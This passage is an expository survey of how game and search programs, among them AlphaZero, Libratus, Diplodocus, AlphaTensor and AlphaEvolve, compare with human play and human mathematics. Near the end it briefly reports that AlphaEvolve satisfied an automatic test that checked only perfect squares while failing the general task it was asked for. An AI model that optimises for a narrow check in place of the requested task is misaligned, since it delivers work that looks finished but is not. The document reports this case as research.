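None of these experiments compared the programs' choices with human ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) made this comparison in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, using games from Lichess, a free chess site. They sorted players into nine bands with ratings from 1100 to 1900 (the average on the site is 1525) and collected about 500,000 positions for each band, leaving out the first ten plies of every game because players often memorise them. They then measured how often a program chose the same move as the person.

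They tested Stockfish at various depths and Leela Chess Zero at various stages of training. Leela is an open-source copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that applied AlphaGo Zero's self-play method to chess. The table shows each version's best match with any band of players. The two halves are separate series, and Leela's internal ratings cannot be compared with human players' ratings.

| Stockfish, search depth | Best match with human moves | Leela, rating during training | Best match with human moves |
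|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1% | 1000 | 26.3% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 1600 | 31.4% |
| 9 | 39.8% | 2200 | 37.1% |
| 11 | 40.6% | 2700 | 40.2% |
| 15 | 41.1% | 3200 | 46.0% |

Stronger play was closer to human play on this measure. The gain was large and steady for Leela but small and uneven for Stockfish, which matched people better at depth 1 than at depth 5. One likely reason for the gain, as in Go, is that a stronger program finds more of the clearly correct moves that people also find. Leela matched people more often in positions with a single good move, which is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

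McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that Stockfish chose different moves at depths 11 and 15 in 31% of positions, yet the deeper search matched human players' moves only half a percentage point more often. This is the most direct evidence from chess on whether deeper search finds stranger moves, and over this range of depths, deeper search did not. As in Go, though, counting matches is a coarse measure.

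The strongest version of Leela chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 in only 47% of positions, so two strong programs of different design differed from each other about as much as either differed from people. A position often has several good moves, and a program's choice among them depends a lot on how it was built.

Another experiment in the same paper points the other way. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a set of networks called Maia, each on 12 million human games from a single rating band, to predict the next human move. The best one matched human moves 52.9% of the time. Adding a tree search of only ten simulations lowered the match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no further difference.

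Both results can hold because the searches started from different places. An untrained Leela plays random moves, which seldom match a person's, so almost any improvement brings it closer to how sensible people play. Maia starts from human play, mistakes included, and lookahead replaces some of those mistakes with better moves that the person did not find. Search and training move a program away from its prior, and whether this brings it closer to human play depends on how closely the prior already resembled it. AlphaGo Zero's partial agreement with professionals fits this pattern, since it too started from random play.

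### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero taught itself chess and beat Stockfish in a 100-game match by 28 wins to none, although some disputed the conditions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, asked whether it had learned the ideas that human players use.

The researchers expressed many human chess concepts as formulas, from simple ones, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, to complex ones, such as king safety. For each concept, they trained a linear model, called a probe, to predict the concept's value from the activity of one layer of AlphaZero's network at one stage of training. If the probe succeeds on positions it has not seen, the network holds information about that concept in an accessible form.

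Many of the probes succeeded. Most concepts began to appear after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run produced similar results. The relative values that the network placed on pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens ended up close to those in beginners' books. A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept, because the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with it. The method also can't find non-human ideas, since it only tests for concepts that people have already defined.

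Training made AlphaZero's opening moves less varied, while human openings became more varied over time. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them roughly equal probability. After a million training steps, its preferences were about as varied as a choice among seven or eight equally likely moves. In the 135 recorded human games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top players' first moves were about as varied as a choice among four equally likely moves. AlphaZero's openings narrowed because it started with every option, including bad ones, and discarded most of them. Human players started with one good move and slowly found that others were playable.

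Some of AlphaZero's preferences were a matter of chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply by moving a rook's pawn, the traditional choice, or with the Berlin Defence, which human experts long thought slightly worse until Kramnik made it fashionable. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the traditional move between 85% and 90%. The two moves are about equally good in theory, and training settled on one or the other at random. Someone who saw only the runs that favoured the Berlin might have concluded that AlphaZero had overturned a long-held human opinion.

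Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, the opposite of McGrath's. Their method had four steps.

1. They took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
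3. They showed an earlier version of the network some positions that exemplified the concept and kept the concept only if that version then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind. This test and the choice of a suitably ignorant earlier version eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on games between top human players. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

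The last step gives indirect evidence that the concepts are absent from human games. It compares the activity inside AlphaZero's network for two sets of 17,184 positions, one from AlphaZero's games and one from human games. In one of the last layers, the AlphaZero positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human ones along 7,857. The difference of about 5% suggests that self-play reached some ideas missing from human games, but that these ideas are a small part of what the network represents.

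Schut and colleagues then tested whether four leading grandmasters, Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, could learn the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The four scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the last of these gains amounts to one extra puzzle. Together, the grandmasters solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's calculations and 24 of 52 afterward. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so part of the gain may have come from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero generally plays.

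The grandmasters described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural", but the examples consist largely of familiar parts. In one position, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreats the bishop, a trick human players know well. Less familiar is a queen sacrifice several moves later, in a line that AlphaZero considered but did not predict would be played. It would give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, then continue developing its other pieces without soon regaining the queen. The sacrifice works only because of the earlier pawn move. In another position, AlphaZero advances the pawn next to its own king, which most players would avoid as too dangerous.

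Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero often prioritizes different principles than people do in a given position, giving less weight to counting pieces and more to space and activity. They also attribute some of its strange play to its training objective, which didn't reward quick wins, so it sometimes chooses a slow win where a person would simplify the position and finish the game. Deeper lookahead has little to do with these moves, as with AlphaGo's moves that disregard the size of its win.

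### How much room is left

Chess experts suspected early on that perfect play leads to a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, to this effect, although 75% of the games in his own 1886 title match had a winner. Modern players make far fewer mistakes, and fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner.

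Correspondence chess shows what happens when people and programs work together with plenty of time. Players send their moves over months or years and may consult the strongest programs, as contributors to the US Chess forum note in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, long before programs could help. The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and ten players shared the title. Of its 136 games, 126 were drawn. The other ten were won by default because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, had died, according to Tani (2025) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

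This is strong evidence that a stronger program would gain almost nothing over the best current play from the normal starting position, though it does not prove that chess is a draw. Such a program could still play new moves, but they would lead to the same result.

Matches between programs had the same problem, so their organisers changed the starting positions. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game match between two programs. According to a 2022 report on the African Chess Confederation's website, the programs had become so strong that only heavily biased openings could separate them. The organisers choose an opening that gives one side a comfortable advantage, and the programs play it twice, swapping sides. If the bias is too great, both programs win with the better side, and the pair of games doesn't show which program is stronger.

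The draw rate in these matches is therefore a poor measure of how much room for improvement remains. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in 100 games for each of the two finals that ended in 2019, and 36 draws for the 2026 final. Chessdom also reports that Stockfish gets noticeably stronger every season, so the drop does not mean that the programs became worse at defending. Jeroen Noomen, who helps select the openings, attributed the growing number of tied pairs to riskier lines, which Chessdom describes as necessary with programs this strong. *Season 27 superfinal games 71-80* (2024) recorded five tied pairs in a row in the final that ended in January 2025, and White won both games in four of them.

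How much a stronger chess program can gain thus depends on the starting position. At the top level, it can gain hardly anything from a balanced position. Extra strength still matters in positions close to the line between a draw and a win, and Stockfish beat the challenger Reckless by 59 points to 41 in 2026. However, the organisers chose these positions, and *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that the programs had almost no freedom in the opening, so any oddity there came from people. Once the programs were free to choose, they often played the same moves. In one pair of games in which Stockfish and Leela swapped sides, both made the same moves for 21 plies.

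## Poker and Diplomacy: strategies experts avoided as too risky

The odd moves in Go and chess were mostly ones experts had not thought of or had misjudged. In poker and the board game Diplomacy, programs did well with strategies that experts knew and had rejected. Every poker player knows that the rules allow a $10,000 bet into a $200 pot, but good players did not make such bets. The strategy was improbable and surprising, but it had been recorded before.

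### How Libratus computed its play

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards over four rounds of betting. In the no-limit form, a player may bet all their chips at any time. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points.

Because the cards in poker are hidden, the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes it and with which hands. If a player makes big bets only with strong hands, the opponent will fold, and if the player bluffs constantly, the opponent will call. The search therefore has to produce a probability for each action with each hand, rather than a single best move. The ideal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy and takes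 each seat equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how their program Libratus approximated such a strategy. They first shrank the game by allowing only certain bet sizes and treating similar hands as identical. For example, they sorted the 55 million possible situations in the third betting round into 2.5 million groups. The program then played this smaller game against itself, using a method called *regret minimisation*.

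Suppose the program is equally likely to fold, call or raise at some point, and that in one simulated hand these would have earned 0, 60 and −30 chips. Its average result is 10, so its "regret" for not having called is 50, while the regrets for folding and raising are −10 and −40. It chooses only among actions with positive regret, so next time it always calls. If the three actions would then have earned 0, −40 and 100, the program subtracts its actual result of −40 from each and adds the differences to its earlier regrets. The totals are now 30 for folding, 50 for calling and 100 for raising, and it will choose the actions in those proportions. Over a very large number of hands, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium of the smaller game. Brown and Sandholm call the result the blueprint.

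Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand. From the third round at the latest, it solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail, considering every possible holding separately. It could not solve this part in isolation, because an opponent who does badly against one part of a strategy can play to reach another part instead. The new solution therefore had to leave the opponent about as badly off as the blueprint did, for every hand the opponent might hold. If the opponent bet an amount Libratus had not planned for, it solved the rest of the hand again with that amount included. Overnight, it computed replies to the opening-round bet sizes its opponents had used most that day.

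Libratus did not learn from human games or use a neural network. Dharna and colleagues call it neural-network-based, but it was DeepStack, another poker program of the time, that used a neural network.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It won by 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, was $100, so Libratus won an average of $14.70 a hand, or about $1.8 million in total. The chips had no cash value (HPCwire, 2017). Each evening, the researchers gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held that day, including the many that opponents normally never see. Brown told Imbue, an AI company, that the aim had been a strategy opponents could not beat even if they knew it, and the match was a fairly severe test of this.

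Brown and Sandholm also varied the search, but only to measure strength. Against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier champion program, the blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (margin of error 15). With re-solving during the hand, Libratus won by 63 (margin of error 28). These results don't show whether re-solving made its bets more unusual. Most of the bet sizes in the blueprint came from a menu that the researchers had based on the sizes earlier programs commonly used, so the search did not invent them. The search determined how often to use each size and with which hands.

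### Why very large bets work

Brown and Sandholm, posting as No-Limit-AI (2017) in *Science AMA Series*, said that people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot. Players call a bet larger than the pot an *overbet*.

A simplified final round shows why overbets can be profitable. The pot holds $100. Out of every 100 hands, the bettor has 44 that would win a showdown and 56 that would lose one. The opponent always has a hand in between and can't tell which kind the bettor holds. With no betting, the bettor wins the pot 44 times and averages $44 a hand.

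Now suppose the bettor bets $1,000 with all 44 strong hands and with 40 of the worthless ones. If the opponent always folds, the bettor wins $100 on 84 hands, an average of $84 over all 100 hands. If the opponent always calls, the bettor wins $1,100 on each of the 44 strong hands and loses $1,000 on each of the 40 bluffs, which also averages $84, so the opponent does equally badly either way. With a bet of $100, the right number of bluffs is 22, and the average is only $66. A larger bet gives the opponent worse odds for calling, so the bettor can bluff more often without making calls profitable.

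| Bet into a $100 pot | Bluffs among the 56 worthless hands | Average win per hand | Standard deviation if the opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $44 | $50 |
| $100 | 22 | $66 | $124 |
| $1,000 | 40 | $84 | $962 |

The bettor must balance strong hands and bluffs. If the bettor bets $1,000 with all 56 worthless hands, an opponent who always calls will win $76 a hand on average. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent folds every time and the bettor's average winnings fall back to $44. The example assumes that the opponent never holds the best hand. When the opponent might, a huge bet tends to make weaker hands fold and stronger hands call, so overbets suit only some situations.

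In the podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (Imbue, 2023), Brown said that top players had long ignored overbets because they associated the tactic with bad players who go all in for no reason. He recalled professionals with the second-best possible hand agonising for five minutes over whether to call an overbet. According to Brown, the professionals said afterwards that overbetting was one of the main things they would do more, and it has since become much more popular in high-stakes games. This is the developer's own account, and Libratus's margin of victory reflects all of its play, so it is unclear how much the overbets contributed.

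Experts could easily have missed the advantage. Brown and Sandholm say that people can balance only one or two bet sizes, while the program balances about ten. The advantage is also slow to show up in play. In the example, the $1,000 bet earns $18 more per hand than the $100 bet, but if the opponent always calls, it takes nearly 3,000 such hands for the total gain to equal one standard deviation of luck.

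### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and attacks often fail without support, so players need allies even though only one can win. In the no-press version, also called Gunboat, players can't send messages and must signal their intentions through their orders.

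*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained only on games against itself. The first test was a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA won 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

The same method did badly in the seven-player game. An average player scores one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One copy of DORA scored about 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, while a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Two DORAs from separate training runs were also incompatible. One copy of either scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other.

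The likely reason is that Diplomacy has many workable sets of conventions. If two players want to attack a third, they must agree, without speaking, on which unit will attack and which will support. Either arrangement works if both players choose it. DORA learned one set of conventions in training, while human players had settled on another, so its unusual play worked well with copies of itself but poorly with people. In a two-player contest like chess, a stronger strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's cooperation.

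### A dial for distance from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a way to control how far a program strays from human habits. They first trained a network to imitate human players. Their search then maximised

expected score − λ × (KL divergence from the imitation)

where KL divergence is the measure of distance between probability distributions introduced earlier, and λ (lambda) sets the price of that distance. If λ is infinite, the program simply imitates people. If it is zero, the program pursues the score and ignores precedent.

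If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best strategy under this rule gives each option a probability proportional to its human probability multiplied by e^(expected score/λ). The two moves in the Go example had human probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0001, so the program would play them equally often when the improbable move's expected score is higher by λ × ln 4,000, or about 8.3λ. At λ = 0.1, that is 83% of all the points in the game, a difference that almost never occurs. At λ = 0.01 it is 8.3 percentage points, and at λ = 0.0001 it is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

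Jacob and colleagues tried several values of λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from human play, in no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as a program that only imitated humans, and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it was less human-like but stronger, and it beat search with no penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human orders.

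They also tested chess and Go, where the constant c in Monte Carlo tree search plays a similar role, since a larger c keeps the search closer to the prior. The chess results qualify the earlier finding that lookahead made Maia, the network trained on human chess games, less human-like. For the version trained on the strongest players, 50 simulations with a suitable c raised the match with human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, while a smaller c lowered it to 52.4%.

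The next step was to build the penalty into training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus, a program that learned by self-play, starting from about 46,000 online human games. Its training modeled some players as staying close to human habits (high λ) and others as freer (low λ). Diplodocus-Low trained with values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. When choosing orders in real games, both versions used 0.0001 after the first turn, so they differed only in their training.

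The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% of the points and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% and ranked third, and DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard error on both Diplodocus scores was 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

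Changing λ in training made little difference to strength. In a larger test against other programs, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The change affected style more. Three experts each reviewed seven games by each program without knowing which was which. One called Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring", and praised Diplodocus-Low for beautiful and effective play. Another thought Diplodocus-Low was very weak because it abandoned its own position for dubious adventures, most of which failed. The third found that Diplodocus-Low sometimes made plays that no one would expect from a human but that were stronger. The experts saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

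Without the penalty, more training took both DORA and a version of it that started from human games further from human play. Diplodocus-High, trained with the penalty, became much stronger and still predicted human orders well. In chess, more self-play had brought Leela closer to human play. The games probably differ because good chess moves are good whoever is playing, while many good Diplomacy orders are good only if the other players share the convention.

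### Naval Germany and an abandoned England

Dharna and colleagues reported the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy with messages. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it often built mainly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, and its western border lay open to France, but Zijlstra says the strategy was extremely effective. Most French players had a chance to attack and did not, because they did not see a fleet-based Germany as a threat.

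In one game as England, Diplodocus gave up its entire homeland, so it could no longer build new units. It later recaptured its home centres and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra describes this as a particularly stunning example of its general habit of leaving areas that people consider vital in order to seize more defensible ones. This is only one success, however. The expert who thought Diplodocus-Low very weak described another game as England in which its units were in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh, an English home centre.

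Zijlstra has adopted part of the approach. When under attack, he now makes for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of defending his home centres first. He suspects the full German opening would improve his average, but he does not play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. People learn from experience to wait and see who seems friendly before they commit, which gives more consistent results.

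### Whether the programs were reckless

According to Dharna and colleagues, human experts in both cases keep a wide safety margin to avoid bad outcomes, while a program that maximises expected reward gets a higher average reward by giving up that margin.

Libratus's large bets in poker were risky in that they caused bigger swings, but this did not make the strategy unreliable. In the table above, a large bet wins modestly more on average, with a much wider spread of results. Both players started every hand of the match with $20,000 in chips, so a disastrous hand could not reduce Libratus's chips for the next one. Under those rules, maximising the average is correct. A person playing with savings can go broke, and may sensibly prefer the $100 bet. The overbets also did not rely on opponents making mistakes, because the program was approximating an equilibrium.

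The Diplomacy scoring system used to train Diplodocus rewards gambles. When nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If six players hold five centres and one holds four, each of the six scores 15%. If one player holds ten and the others four each, the leader scores 51%. A player with five centres would therefore raise their expected score from 15% to about 26% by taking an even chance of ten centres or elimination, though their results would be less consistent.

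The tournament figures suggest that the programs' results may have been more variable than those of human players. Each Diplodocus version had a standard error of 4 points over 50 games, which implies that its scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points. For the two people who played more than 50 games, the standard deviation was 21 to 23 points. But the published errors are rounded, and players who win more often usually have a wider spread anyway. The two Diplodocus versions had the same rounded error, so these figures give no sign that the more adventurous one was less consistent.

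One expert reviewer judged that Diplodocus-Low's high-risk plays were generally correct in single games, but that it gambled too much for a tournament. The reviewer added that tournament strategy was probably outside its remit, since it was playing for the score of each game.

Besides having a wide spread of results, the German opening was risky because it depended on France not attacking, and Diplodocus estimated that chance using a model of how people usually play. Unlike a balanced overbet, the opening could lose its value once enough French players learned to attack a Germany with no armies at home.

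## Matrix multiplication: from AlphaTensor to a proved limit

Nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from perfect play, so it is hard to say how much a stronger one could still discover. Progress in matrix multiplication is easier to measure. A method for multiplying two grids of numbers is either correct or incorrect, anyone can count its steps, and a proof from November 2026 established how fast the number of steps must grow as the grids get larger. Researchers have applied several kinds of search to the problem since 2022, and we can now compare the results with that limit.

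### Strassen's seven products

To get one entry of the product of two matrices, you take a row of the first and a column of the second, multiply the matching entries, and add up the results. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), and computing it this way takes eight multiplications.

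In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- P1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- P2 = (c + d)e
- P3 = a(f − h)
- P4 = d(g − e)
- P5 = (a + b)h
- P6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- P7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 and P3 + P5, and the bottom row is P2 + P4 and P1 − P2 + P3 + P6. The top-right entry is easy to check, since P3 + P5 = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

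For single numbers this isn't worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. But the eight letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. Strassen's method then applies to each of the seven block products, and again inside those. For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, ten levels of this take about 282 million multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion for the schoolbook method.

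Each doubling of the size of the matrices multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the number of steps grows as n^2.807 (2.807 is the base-two logarithm of 7) instead of n^3. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because any method has to write down the n² entries of the answer.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* describes how two subfields grew out of Strassen's discovery. One tries to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication, even if the resulting algorithms are impractical. The other looks for the fewest multiplications needed for matrices of particular small sizes. Search programs were first used in the second subfield.

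### AlphaTensor's single-player game

DeepMind's AlphaTensor treats a matrix multiplication algorithm as a way of taking apart a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2-by-2 matrices the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each choice of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second, and an entry of the answer. A cell holds 1 if the product of the two chosen matrix entries is a term in the chosen entry of the answer. Eight cells hold 1 and the other 56 hold 0. For example, the cell for b, g and "top left" holds 1 because the top-left entry of the answer is ae + bg.

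Each multiplication in an algorithm has its own array. Strassen's P5 is (a + b)h, which he subtracts in the top-left entry and adds in the top-right one. Its array holds −1 in the two cells that pair a or b with h in the top left, 1 in the two matching cells for the top right, and 0 everywhere else. The arrays of all seven products add up to the array for matrix multiplication. Any set of such simple arrays that adds up to this target gives a correct algorithm, with one multiplication per array.

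Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, turned the search for matrix multiplication algorithms into a single-player game. The board starts as the target array, each move subtracts one simple array, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Reaching all zeros proves that the algorithm works, so the evaluator cannot accept an incorrect one. The game is difficult because there are so many possible moves. In one setting there are more than 10^33 at each step, about 30 orders of magnitude more than in Go.

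AlphaTensor plays the game using AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network guides Monte Carlo tree search, and it started without being given any known algorithms. Its developers also trained it on artificial puzzles, made by adding up random simple arrays, in which the task is to recover the arrays from their sum. This is hard, but a program that makes a puzzle already has its solution, so it can easily generate as many solved examples as needed.

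During training, AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and then beat the published records for some matrix sizes. The schoolbook method multiplies a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix with 100 multiplications. People had reduced that to 80, and AlphaTensor needed 76. For two 4-by-4 matrices, applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, the first improvement in 50 years.

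The 47-multiplication algorithm works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Pairs of identical unwanted terms cancel there, so an algorithm can rely on cancellations that fail for ordinary numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, the record for 4-by-4 matrices stayed at 49 multiplications.

AlphaTensor also found up to thousands of previously unrecorded algorithms at each size, all equal to the best known count and therefore tied on the game's score. When Fawzi and colleagues changed the score to running time on a particular chip, the search found algorithms that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones on that hardware, so the differences between tied algorithms had some practical value.

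### Searching by small changes

One of AlphaTensor's new records, multiplying two 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 with 96 multiplications instead of 98, lasted about a week. Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI* reported that two researchers in Linz, Austria, had already reduced the count to 95.

*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) describes a method that needs no neural network. It starts from a correct algorithm and changes it in small steps that keep it correct. If two of the algorithm's products share a factor, say P×Q and P×R, the program can replace P×Q with P×(Q + R) and subtract P×R wherever P×Q was used. This change, called a flip, gives a different algorithm with the same number of multiplications. The program makes flips at random, and occasionally reaches two products that share a factor and are also used in the same places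 in the answer. The program then merges them into one, since P×Q + P×R = P×(Q + R), which removes a multiplication.

*Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) improved the method by searching a far smaller space, containing only algorithms that stay the same under certain rearrangements. It reduced the lowest known number of multiplications in ordinary arithmetic from 97 to 93 for two 5-by-5 matrices and from 160 to 153 for two 6-by-6 matrices. This is consistent with the argument that a search over a larger set does at least as well, because that argument assumes the search covers the whole set. A random walk covers only a tiny part of a space this size, and Moosbauer and Poole restricted it to a part where good algorithms are more common.

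The starting algorithm also matters, because it serves as the prior in this kind of search. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, started from the new 5-by-5 and 6-by-6 algorithms and walked to better methods for several rectangular sizes. Starting from the schoolbook algorithm works well for small sizes but is not always best for larger ones.

None of these results lowered the known upper bound on ω. The 6-by-6 method with 153 multiplications, applied recursively, would give an exponent of 2.8075, slightly worse than Strassen's 2.8074. A method with 152 would have beaten Strassen's, but not the exponent of about 2.37 that theorists had already reached by other means.

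### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches over computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the better programs go into a database that supplies the model's next starting points. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve's approach to matrix multiplication a "meta-search". AlphaTensor searched for algorithms directly, whereas AlphaEvolve rewrote a numerical program that searches for them, judging each change by whether the program then found algorithms with fewer multiplications.

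AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes the developers tried, beat it for 14 and did worse for two. The result that drew the most attention was a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice.

Some readers objected that Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. He had, but under a different rule. The trick behind such methods, due to Shmuel Winograd, is visible in a sum of two products:

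x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right side has three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ involves only a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only a column of the second, so you compute each once and reuse it. Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices this way takes 32 multiplications for the 16 entries of the answer, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, which is also 48. Waksman's version takes 46.

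Expanding the first bracketed product gives a term y₂x₂, where the left side needs x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, because the order of multiplication matters. The trick therefore fails when the entries are blocks, so it can't be applied to blocks within blocks, which is how small savings turn into large ones. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods avoid this problem by always keeping entries of the first matrix on the left in each product.

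| Method for two 4-by-4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works | Exponent when applied to blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | Everywhere | 3 |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Everywhere | 2.807 |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Modulo 2 | 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers | 2.792 |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | Entries whose order doesn't matter | Not applicable |

AlphaEvolve's result was therefore new for methods that work on blocks, but Waksman's method remains better for a single pair of small matrices of ordinary numbers. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025), which used random flips to search for methods like Waksman's, also lists 46 multiplications for this size.

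The complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave a version with rational coefficients, which they obtained from AlphaEvolve's method by a change of coordinates. Replacing A with PAQ⁻¹ and B with QBR⁻¹ turns the product into P(AB)R⁻¹, and undoing P and R recovers AB. Each choice of P, Q and R therefore gives another correct algorithm with the same number of multiplications, and for a suitable choice all the imaginary parts vanish. Dumas and his co-authors did the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication method for a 3-by-4 and a 4-by-7 matrix, where multiplying some rows and columns by the square root of −1 was enough. Much of what made AlphaEvolve's complex algorithms look so much stranger than Strassen's was therefore due to the choice of coordinates.

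Google DeepMind also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It reported that the system rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. A match could mean that the known solution is the best possible or that both people and AlphaEvolve failed to find a better one. The percentages don't carry over to mathematics in general, because the developers chose the problems and only used ones where a program can score an answer automatically.

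A search guided by an automatic score optimizes only for what the score covers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a puzzle in which the prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number n, while the test checked only perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for all perfect squares but for only some other values of n.

### From 2.371 to 9/4

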